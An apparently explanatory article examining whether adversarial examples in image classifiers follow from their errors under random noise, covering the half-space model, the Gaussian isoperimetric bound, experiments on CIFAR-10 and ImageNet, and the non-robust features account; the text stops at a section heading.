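# Are adversarial examples just errors under random noise?

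## The two kinds of error and the claim that connects them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "truck". The best classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that these networks have reached or passed human accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test made of everyday photographs. But they fail in two ways that people mostly do not. Random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, makes them mislabel pictures they otherwise get right. A change too small to notice also makes them mislabel pictures if someone chooses it to cause an error. Researchers call a picture altered in this second way an adversarial example.

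Errors under random noise surprised few people, but adversarial examples looked like a mystery. In 2019, Nicolas Ford, Justin Gilmer, Nicholas Carlini and Ekin Dogus Cubuk argued that people should expect adversarial examples given the errors under noise. An image has thousands of dimensions, and in so many dimensions even a small error rate under noise means that some errors lie very close to the original image. However, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still lists as an open question whether adversarial examples arise from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks.

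### Pictures as points

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each photograph is therefore a list of n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. We can treat this list as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, where changing the picture moves the point. A classifier assigns a label to every point in the space, including the vast majority that look like television static. The points it labels wrongly form its error set, E. Researchers usually assume that small changes to the original picture, called the clean image, don't change its correct label, so a panda with a few slightly brighter pixels is still a panda.

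*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) gives the two common ways to measure the size of a change. Write δ₁, …, δₙ for the changes to the n values. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, ignoring signs. They can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 and an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.031. Turning one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in both, which is smaller in ℓ2 but the largest possible in ℓ∞. Researchers usually assume that an attacker can make any change within a limit on one of these distances, and they call the set of allowed changes the threat model.

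The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph correctly. For each value in the picture, Goodfellow and his colleagues worked out whether raising it would increase or decrease the network's loss, the penalty for a wrong answer that training is meant to reduce. They then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the loss. On GoogLeNet's scale, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph looks the same as the original, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

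Random noise also moves the point, but not in a chosen direction. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ adds to each value an independent random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with typical size σ. The squared ℓ2 distance between the noisy image and the clean one is therefore a sum of n squared random numbers, each averaging σ². The sum averages nσ², so the distance is about σ√n. This distance varies little between noisy copies because, with thousands of terms, the large and small ones balance out. For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.1, it is about 5.5, and nearly every noisy copy is between 5.3 and 5.8 from the clean image, so the copies form a thin shell around it. In any single direction fixed beforehand, however, the noise typically moves the image by only about σ, here 0.1, because the total movement is spread over all 3,072 dimensions.

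The noise error rate, μ, is the share of noisy copies of an image that fall in the error set, and it depends on the image and on σ. The adversarial distance is the distance from the clean image to the nearest point of the error set. We can estimate μ by making many noisy copies and counting the mistakes. The adversarial distance is much harder to measure because the space is too large to search for the nearest error. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on this distance, since there may be a nearer error that it didn't find.

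The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes a picture in repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves it back within the size limit whenever a step crosses it. Adversarial training runs this kind of attack during training and teaches the network to label the resulting pictures correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. It labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. The defence therefore worked in part, but it reduced accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for the same type of network with ordinary training.

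### Why the discovery of 2013 was strange

The modern puzzle dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, using a numerical optimizer because the exact answer is too hard to compute. For every network and picture they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. In one set of randomly chosen illustrations, the network labeled altered ImageNet photographs of various subjects as ostriches.

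They also tried random noise, so the two kinds of error can be compared. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, each 28 by 28 pixels (n = 784). One small network classified all of its training digits correctly. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, or an ℓ2 length of about 1.6, reduced its accuracy on those digits to zero. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 was nearly twice as long and caused no errors. At σ = 0.3, the noise was about five times as long as the adversarial changes, and the error rate was 5%. At σ = 1, a person could hardly read the digits, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

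Such results clashed with the assumption that a network that labels thousands of unfamiliar test pictures correctly has learned something general about the classes, and is at least reliable right next to a picture it gets right. Szegedy and his co-authors noted that this kind of local smoothness normally holds in computer vision. To explain why the test set hardly ever contains such errors if they lie beside virtually every test picture, they suggested that the errors might be extremely improbable yet scattered everywhere, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. They said they did not know how often such errors occur.

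The errors were also not limited to one network. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained networks on each part. They took adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half and enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1 per pixel. A network trained on the second half misclassified 43% of these. With Gaussian noise of the same size, it misclassified 2.7% of digits, only slightly more than the 2.1% it misclassified without noise. Any account of adversarial examples has to explain both this transfer between networks and the short distances.

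Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity, a simpler explanation than scattered pockets. A linear classifier multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average magnitude m, and an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction its weight favours, the total shifts by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. In a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99%. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. When they moved pictures steadily along an attack direction, they also found errors in long unbroken stretches, which counts against the comparison with the rational numbers.

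In the same sum, random noise does much less damage because each value moves up or down by ε at random and most of the nudges cancel. With weights of equal size, the total typically shifts by about εm√n, which is smaller than the adversarial shift by a factor of √n, or 28 for an MNIST digit and 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Within two years of the discovery, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that resistance to random noise and resistance to adversarial changes are clearly distinct properties of a classifier. Later results, cited in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), show that the ratio between the two, measured in ℓ2, grows as the square root of the number of dimensions for linear classifiers and for some more general ones.

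The mathematical link between noise and adversarial distance was partly in place before 2019. Researchers had used it mainly to explain why networks that handle noise well can be so easy to attack. Ford and his co-authors reasoned in the opposite direction, starting from the mistakes networks make in noise and asking how near the closest mistake should be.

### Three readings of the noise claim

Their answer has since circulated in several strengths, and evidence for a weak version often gets quoted in support of a stronger one.

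On the modest reading, adversarial errors are no closer to an image than the error rate under noise would suggest. This claim needs a rule for converting an error rate into an expected distance, and Ford et al. used one that treats the boundary of the error set near an image as flat. In *The Robustness Problem*, a 2020 talk at Stanford, Gilmer gave the example that a 1% error rate on random changes of length 79 implies an adversarial example at a length of about 0.5. Measuring distances can test such a prediction but not establish why the network makes errors in noise.

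The middle reading is that errors under noise and adversarial errors share an underlying cause, though it leaves open what that cause is. This goes beyond a claim about distances, since two quantities can be related through geometry alone even when the errors behind them have different causes. If the cause is shared, a method that reduces one kind of error should usually reduce the other.

On the strong reading, error under noise fully explains adversarial vulnerability. A network that stopped making errors under noise would no longer be vulnerable, and we would need no other facts about the data or the network to explain where adversarial errors lie or why they transfer. This is the easiest of the three readings to refute, because one source of adversarial errors unrelated to noise would be enough.

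Ford and his co-authors assert both the modest reading and the middle one. They give the modest reading in their conclusion, where they ask whether anyone who knows the error rates on corrupted images should be "surprised to find adversarial examples as close as we do", and answer no. They give the middle reading in the abstract. The version published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, 2019), and its abstract calls the two failures "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". They infer that progress on one should come with progress on the other, and they recommend error under noise as a practical check on proposed defences. Some later work cites the paper under Gilmer and some under Ford, because the ICML version lists Gilmer first.

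The title sounds stronger than either statement because "natural consequence" suggests cause and effect. The paper claims logical implication only for small changes to images that are already noisy. For clean images, it relies on the flat boundary and on measurements. Gilmer also acknowledged that the argument doesn't explain why models make errors outside their training distribution at all. One slide defines an adversarial example as "the nearest error" and has three question marks where the explanation for those errors would go.

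A few months after the paper, Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks went further in a comment in the online journal *Distill*. They were responding to work by Andrew Ilyas and others, who had traced adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Gilmer and Hendrycks replied that adversarial examples are no "counterintuitive mystery" and are "expected of models which lack robustness to noise". The modest reading concerns only how close the errors are, whereas on their view fragility under noise should lead us to expect that adversarial examples exist, and little seems left to explain. This is still not quite the strong reading, because they attribute the fragility to models relying on superficial correlations in the data, so error under noise itself has a deeper cause.

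In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that fragility under noise can indicate that a model relies on useful non-robust features. They added that most researchers had instead seen this fragility as a defect that better models would lose, along with their adversarial examples. If Engstrom and colleagues are right about the features, the middle reading could still hold, with non-robust features as the shared condition, but the strong reading could not, because error under noise would be another effect to explain.

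## The case that nearby errors follow from error under noise

Gilmer and colleagues worked out the distances a flat boundary implies and measured how closely real networks match them. They also used a theorem about noisy images that holds for error sets of any shape.

### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose that a classifier labels a clean image correctly, and that a flat boundary at distance d from the image separates the points it labels correctly from those it labels wrongly. The error set E is then a half-space, consisting of every point on the far side of the boundary. This approximation is called the half-space model.

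Whether a noisy copy lands in E depends only on how far the noise moves the image towards the boundary. This movement follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. The noise error rate μ is therefore the chance that this movement exceeds d.

Statisticians write Φ(t) for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(−2.33) = 0.01. The chance that the noise carries the image further than d is the chance that a standard draw exceeds d/σ, and because the curve is symmetric this equals Φ(−d/σ). So μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for the distance gives

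d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a probability to the matching t. Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half, so the minus sign makes the distance positive.

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a linear model that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Its nearest error is therefore 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean image. The number of dimensions does not affect this distance, but it determines how far away the noisy copies are. In three dimensions, a typical copy would be about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error, so the result would not be surprising. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, a typical copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, a typical copy is about 39 away and the nearest error is still at 0.23.

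The geometry of a sphere explains this. Noisy copies of the clean image lie in a thin shell around it that is nearly a sphere, and the flat boundary cuts a cap off that sphere. The cap's share of the surface is the noise error rate. On an ordinary globe, a plane that cuts off 1% of the surface lies at 98% of the radius from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the surface is near the equator, so the plane that cuts off 1% lies at about 4% of the radius from the centre.

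The formula also explains why a network can be very reliable in noise and still have errors nearby. The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Noise error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length (5.54) divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |

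Cutting the error rate under noise ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise, at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. On ImageNet, a change of that size is still almost impossible to see.

### Boundaries that are only nearly flat

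A network's boundary is curved, so the formula is useful only if it stays roughly accurate when the boundary curves slightly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had studied this question in *Robustness of classifiers*, using a slightly different kind of noise. They considered how far an image has to move in a random direction before its label changes. If the boundary is flat, this distance is about √n times the adversarial distance, because a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary. This ratio was already known for linear classifiers.

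They also considered an attacker who can choose the best combination of m random directions, which lowers the factor to √(n/m). An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, which may still be too small to notice in a large photograph.

For curved boundaries, Fawzi and his co-authors proved the same relation up to constant factors, provided that the curvature is small enough. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, without crossing it. The radius of this ball must be at least 5n/m times the adversarial distance. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, that is more than 15,000 times the adversarial distance, so the boundary would have to be extremely flat. They could not measure the curvature of real networks directly in so many dimensions, so the evidence that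 the relation holds in practice comes from their experiments.

They tested LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they searched random subspaces for the smallest change that altered the label. On average, this change was 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as the flat-boundary prediction, even when the subspace had only a hundredth as many dimensions as the input. The agreement is impressive, but they did not measure single random directions, which most resemble ordinary noise. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries also looked nearly straight, except at corners where the regions of two different classes met.

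Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the relation to Gaussian noise and relaxed the condition on the boundary, which may be jagged as long as it stays between two parallel planes near the image. For a linear classifier, their bounds place the length of noise that causes 1% errors between 0.33√n and 1.10√n times the adversarial distance. The exact half-space formula gives 0.43√n, which is within that range.

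### A theorem about noisy images

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes the assumption of flatness unnecessary. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved it in 1974, and Christer Borell proved it independently a year later. Gilmer and colleagues use it to bound the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error. For an error set of any shape that contains a share μ of the noisy copies, this distance is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) if μ is less than one half, with equality when the set is a half-space. If μ is one half or more, the median distance is zero because at least half the copies are already errors.

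The right-hand side is the same as before, but the distance is now measured from the noisy copies instead of the clean image. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy CIFAR-10 copies must have an error within a distance of 0.23, while the noise itself moved each copy about 5.5 from its clean image. No architecture or training method can avoid this while the error rate stays at 1%.

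Gilmer and colleagues explain the inequality by starting with the older problem of finding which field of a given area needs the least fence. The answer is a circular one. If we widen every field by a narrow strip all the way round, the circular field also gains the least area, because its edge is the shortest. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy copy lands in the set, and half-spaces then gain the least.

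Suppose, for example, that the 1% of noisy copies that are errors lie beyond two parallel planes, half of them on each side of the image. Each plane is then 2.58σ from the image, and widening both regions by 1.90σ makes them cover half of all noisy copies. A single half-space containing the same 1% has to widen by 2.33σ to cover half, so the typical noisy copy is closer to an error when the errors are split into two regions.

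The bound follows in one step from the usual statement of the theorem. If we widen a set of probability μ by a distance ε, its probability rises to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). For the set of errors, this lower bound reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error.

When the error set is a half-space, the clean image is exactly as far from the nearest error as the median noisy copy is, because noise is as likely to move a copy away from the boundary as towards it. For other shapes the two distances can differ, so finding where the errors around a clean image lie takes measurements as well as the theorem.

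### How closely networks follow the prediction

Gilmer and colleagues measured five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 classifiers: one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and co-authors. The other two were Inception v3 classifiers for ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images.

For each clean test image, "Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the half-space model were exact, the distance to that error would always be 2.33σ. When distance was plotted against σ, most points were close to the line this predicts, so images that tolerated more noise also tended to be further from their nearest error, by roughly the predicted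 amount.

From this they argued that adversarial examples can be explained without any strange property of the boundary. If a flat boundary already puts errors at the distances where attacks find them, the scattered pockets that Szegedy and his co-authors imagined are not needed to explain them. This is the most persuasive part of the case for the modest reading, because the theory predicts the slope of the line with no constant to adjust.

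Each point in the plot shows the median noise level and median distance for 50 test images, so individual images could stray from the line even if the points lie close to it. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, which the formula associates with a noise level of 0.43, so the plot doesn't show whether the formula holds for images more robust than that. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones.

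The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, with errors further away than expected from its noise error rates. This is consistent with the claim that errors are no closer than noise would suggest, but it means that noise error rates do not fully determine the distance to errors, and that training can change one more than the other. Gilmer and colleagues also identify an adversarially trained MNIST network as an exception, and say that it violates the linearity assumption.

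They made a separate set of measurements on noisy images to compare with the isoperimetric bound. For each test image, they took 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and recorded the median distance to an error. In one comparison, they fixed the noise at σ = 0.1 and let the error rate vary between images. In the other, they used the noise level that gave each image an error rate of 1%. This time, each plotted point represented a single image.

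All five networks came close to the bound. Given how often they fail in noise, their noisy images are almost as far from the nearest error as they could be. This had to be measured, because the bound is only an upper limit on the distance and would also hold if the errors were much closer. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had found a similarly close fit to an optimal bound for networks trained on an artificial dataset.

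A network already near the bound must therefore make fewer errors in noise to move errors much further from its noisy images. Gilmer and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased these distances mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

### Looking at slices of the boundary

They also drew two-dimensional slices through image space, colouring each point by the label the network gives it. Each of the two main slices passes through a clean image, an error found by adding random noise, and an error found by a targeted PGD attack, which aims for one particular wrong label. In both slices, the error region looks like a half-space with a nearly straight edge. The random error and the PGD error lie in the same connected region, and within the slice the PGD error differs from other errors only in being closer to the clean image.

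The numbers fit the half-space model less well than the pictures do. In the CIFAR-10 slice, PGD found an error at 0.159 from the clean image, about twice the paper's half-space prediction of 0.081. That prediction also doesn't match the other published values. At σ = 0.04, with 0.21% of noisy copies labelled "frog", the formula gives 0.115. A prediction of 0.081 would need an error rate of about 2.1%, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The error that PGD found is further away than either prediction.

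In the ImageNet slice, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The half-space model predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the photograph, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error. The network labelled that image "indri", a kind of lemur.

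When PGD finds no error as close as predicted, as on CIFAR-10, either the attack missed one or the boundary curves in a way that leaves more room around the image. Both explanations are consistent with the claim that adversarial errors are no closer than noise would suggest. An error closer than predicted counts against that claim, because it means that the error region bulges towards the image but contains less of the noise than a half-space at the same distance would.

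The indri error could be a serious case of this, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The prediction of 0.246 uses only the copies labelled as poodles, and the paper gives no error rate for indri. If the boundary with indri were flat and only 0.024 away, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri" at σ = 0.08. If the actual rate was close to that, the photograph was easily misclassified under noise and the half-space model holds. If the network labelled very few copies "indri", the model fails badly for this image.

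The appendix has many more slices, most of them through one CIFAR-10 test image on which the error rate was about 1.7% at σ = 0.05. For that image, the half-space formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.106, and PGD found one at 0.12. Gilmer and colleagues also averaged many of the errors that random noise had produced. The parts of the noise parallel to the boundary largely cancelled, so the average was within 0.33 of the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. The network still misclassified the average, as it would if the errors filled a half-space, because the average of points on one side of a flat boundary is on the same side. If the errors had come from scattered pockets around the image, their average would probably have been classified correctly.

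Two of the appendix slices look least like the half-space picture. One passes through the clean image and two random noise errors. Both errors lie just beyond the boundary, which doesn't come near the clean image in this slice. A flat boundary would look much the same, because both noise directions are almost parallel to it, so a plane containing them cuts it at a shallow angle. With this image's numbers, a flat boundary would appear about 1.7 from the clean image in the slice, even though its nearest point overall is only about 0.1 away.

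The other slice is harder to reconcile with a single half-space. It contains a PGD error and a random error with different wrong labels, so the image has at least two separate error regions nearby. The half-space model treats all wrong labels as one region with one boundary. Each image has nine possible wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and 999 in ImageNet, so this simplification could matter a good deal.

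### Tests on other networks

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derived a version of the formula for many classes. They gave each wrong class its own flat boundary and calculated the probability that noise crosses at least one of them. Their formula uses a bell curve in several dimensions that accounts for the angles between the boundaries, because adding up the separate probabilities would count noisy copies that cross two boundaries twice. With only two classes, the formula reduces to μ = Φ(−d/σ).

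The extra boundaries can noticeably increase the predicted distance. If nine flat boundaries are equally far from an image, perpendicular to one another, and together produce a 1% error rate, each must be 3.06σ away, instead of the 2.33σ that the formula gives for one boundary. Han and her co-authors found that real boundaries are far from perpendicular, so the true difference is probably smaller. The correction could still help explain cases in which PGD finds errors further away than the simple formula predicts.

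Han and colleagues compared their estimates with error rates measured on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The networks included transformers, which Gilmer and colleagues did not test, and versions of ResNet-18 trained to different levels of robustness. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the estimates were accurate under weak noise and became less accurate as the noise grew stronger. For more robust versions, they stayed accurate up to higher noise levels, which Han and colleagues attribute to flatter boundaries. Their results support the assumption of flatness under weak noise. However, they calculated the position of each boundary from the network's slope near the image and did not search for errors with PGD, so they did not check the distances to actual adversarial examples.

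Engineers have long estimated how often a structure will fail with the first-order reliability method, which finds the failure closest to normal conditions and treats everything beyond it as a half-space. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, brought this approach to neural networks. They used adversarial attacks to find where a network is likely to fail, took more random samples there, and corrected for the oversampling. This gave accurate estimates of failure rates for various models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Tit and Furon say the method can't handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet. On the smaller images, adversarial examples were evidently a good guide to where random noise causes errors, as we would expect if both belong to the same regions.

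The account also depends on networks still making errors in noise, and newer ones do. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) measured the ImageNet accuracy of 1,174 pretrained models before and after adding Gaussian noise. Some models moved far up or down the ranking, and models that take larger input pictures tended to be more vulnerable to the noise. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared the same pictures at several resolutions and found that adversarial attacks also need less distortion as resolution rises, across a range of architectures. The half-space formula predicts part of this. If σ and μ stay the same, so does the distance to the nearest error, and an attacker can spread that distance over more pixels, changing each one less. If the error rate in noise rises with resolution, the nearest error also moves closer.

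*Complexity Matters* (2024) compared networks by their effective dimensionality, a measure of how many of a network's parameters the training data determine. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks with a higher effective dimensionality generally did worse under both adversarial attacks and Gaussian noise, with a few exceptions. The middle reading predicts this kind of result, in which the two weaknesses go together across networks. But a correlation over a limited set of networks is weak evidence of a shared cause, and it gives little information about whether the distances match the formula.

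Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements of boundaries in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, on two kinds of ResNet, they searched for the smallest change that caused an error, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions between these. The distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and across a large subspace the boundary was only slightly further away than at its closest point. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated points, which rules out the scattered pockets that Szegedy and co-authors suggested.

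The same result shows that a single half-space is too simple a model. A flat boundary is close to an image in only one direction. If an attacker looks for errors in 50 directions at right angles to one another, at least one of the errors must be about seven times as far away as the nearest error, because the directions cannot all point straight at the same plane. Paiton and colleagues found short distances, so a typical image must have several boundaries near it, or curved ones.

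They also found that the boundary was noticeably more curved within the subspaces they had identified by attacking the network than within random subspaces, and that adversarial training made it flatter. Random noise moves an image almost entirely in directions where the boundary is less curved and the flat approximation is better. This would help to explain why the half-space formula predicts distances as well as it does, even though the boundary is more complicated in the directions that an attacker looks for. However, Paiton and colleagues did not measure error rates in noise, so they could not test the formula. None of these later studies repeats the original comparison between the noise level that causes 1% errors and the distance at which PGD finds an error, so the direct evidence for that relationship still comes from the five networks tested in 2019.

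## The case that classifiers use real patterns that people ignore

The half-space formula converts an error rate under noise into a distance, but it doesn't explain why a network's boundary is where it is or which way it faces. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT offered an explanation a few months after the noise paper, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that people don't notice, and that an attack succeeds by reversing them.

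### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They work with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over pictures and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature tends to agree with the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees after the most damaging change an attacker can make:

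E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach with any change δ in the threat model. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero, but an attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

Suppose a picture consists of only two numbers. The strong number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The faint number averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. After scaling, the usefulness of the strong number is 0.89 and that of the faint number is 0.93, so the faint number is slightly more useful. An attacker who can move the picture by 0.1 lowers the strong number's usefulness only to 0.80, but lowers the faint number's to −0.93.

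For features that are weighted sums of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that usefulness under attack is

E[y · f(x)] − ε‖a‖\*/‖a‖_Σ,

where ε is the attacker's limit and a is the list of weights. The numerator ‖a‖\* measures how fast an attacker can shift the sum, and the denominator ‖a‖_Σ how much the sum varies across real pictures. A feature is therefore fragile when real pictures differ little along it, as they do in the faint number.

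Ordinary training favours such a feature whenever it reduces errors on the training data. In the two-number example, the most accurate classifier gives the strong number a weight of 4 and the faint number a weight of 125. It mislabels 0.07% of pictures, compared with 2.3% for a classifier that uses only the strong number. But its boundary is only 0.08 from a typical picture, while the other classifier's boundary is 1 away. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general case, in which each class follows a bell curve in many dimensions. They prove that, for a given total variance, the most accurate classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

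Goh looked for useful but fragile features in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. None of the main directions in which these photographs vary was both useful and fragile. Fine-grained directions were more fragile than coarse ones, but also less useful. Adding up many of the weak, fragile directions produced a feature that was useful and still fragile, which suggests that such a feature can be a faint pattern spread across the whole picture.

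### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 training set. For every training picture, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the picture to that class, keeping the change within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. They then relabeled the picture as the target class. A photo of a dog might now have the label "cat", though it still looked like the same dog to a person.

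They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. A person who learned the classes from these pictures would do badly on the test. The new network scored far above the 10% that guessing would give.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
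| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed permutation of classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds, and the limit on changes there was 3.

In the random version, the visible object has almost no relation to the new label. In the fixed permutation, every class takes the label of the next class on the list, so all the cats are labeled "deer". The visible object therefore predicts the label perfectly during training, but a network that had learned from it would label the test cats "deer". The new network gave 16.2% of test photographs the next class's label and 43.7% the correct label, so it had learned more from the small changes than from the objects.

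Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure using an adversarially trained network to make the changes. Changes this small rarely alter such a network's answer, so they should contain little that is useful. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with the fixed permutation. In the permutation case, the new network now followed the shifted labels on 65.5% of test photographs. The original result therefore depends on making the changes with an ordinarily trained network. That result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of test photographs, where accuracy was 55% with random targets and 44% with the fixed permutation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

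Engstrom and colleagues explained why this outcome was not inevitable. A network might by accident have given weight to a pattern with no bearing on real photographs. Attacks on it would add or remove that pattern, and a new network trained on the altered images would learn it. The new network would then fail the test, because the pattern would not help it classify real photographs.

### A training set without the fragile patterns

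In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they picked a different picture at random and altered it until it produced almost the same activations as the training picture in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered picture the training picture's label. Patterns that the adversarially trained network doesn't use would then come from the random picture and be unrelated to the label. For comparison, they made another training set in the same way using a normally trained network.

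| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 pictures | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy at the smaller attack limit from 4.5% to 48.2%. This is good evidence that the data matter and that ordinary training does not always produce equally vulnerable networks. At the larger limit, however, the network lacked most of the protection that adversarial training gives. Crawford and colleagues found an even wider gap with ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255, where a network trained on the rebuilt pictures was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

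Crawford and co-authors also examined the successful attacks and concluded that the network had gone back to using fragile patterns. They suggest that robust features can contain non-robust ones, and that a dataset can't determine which a network will use. If so, the two kinds of feature are harder to separate than was assumed in this experiment, and the relabelling experiment is the better evidence.

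### Which way the errors lie

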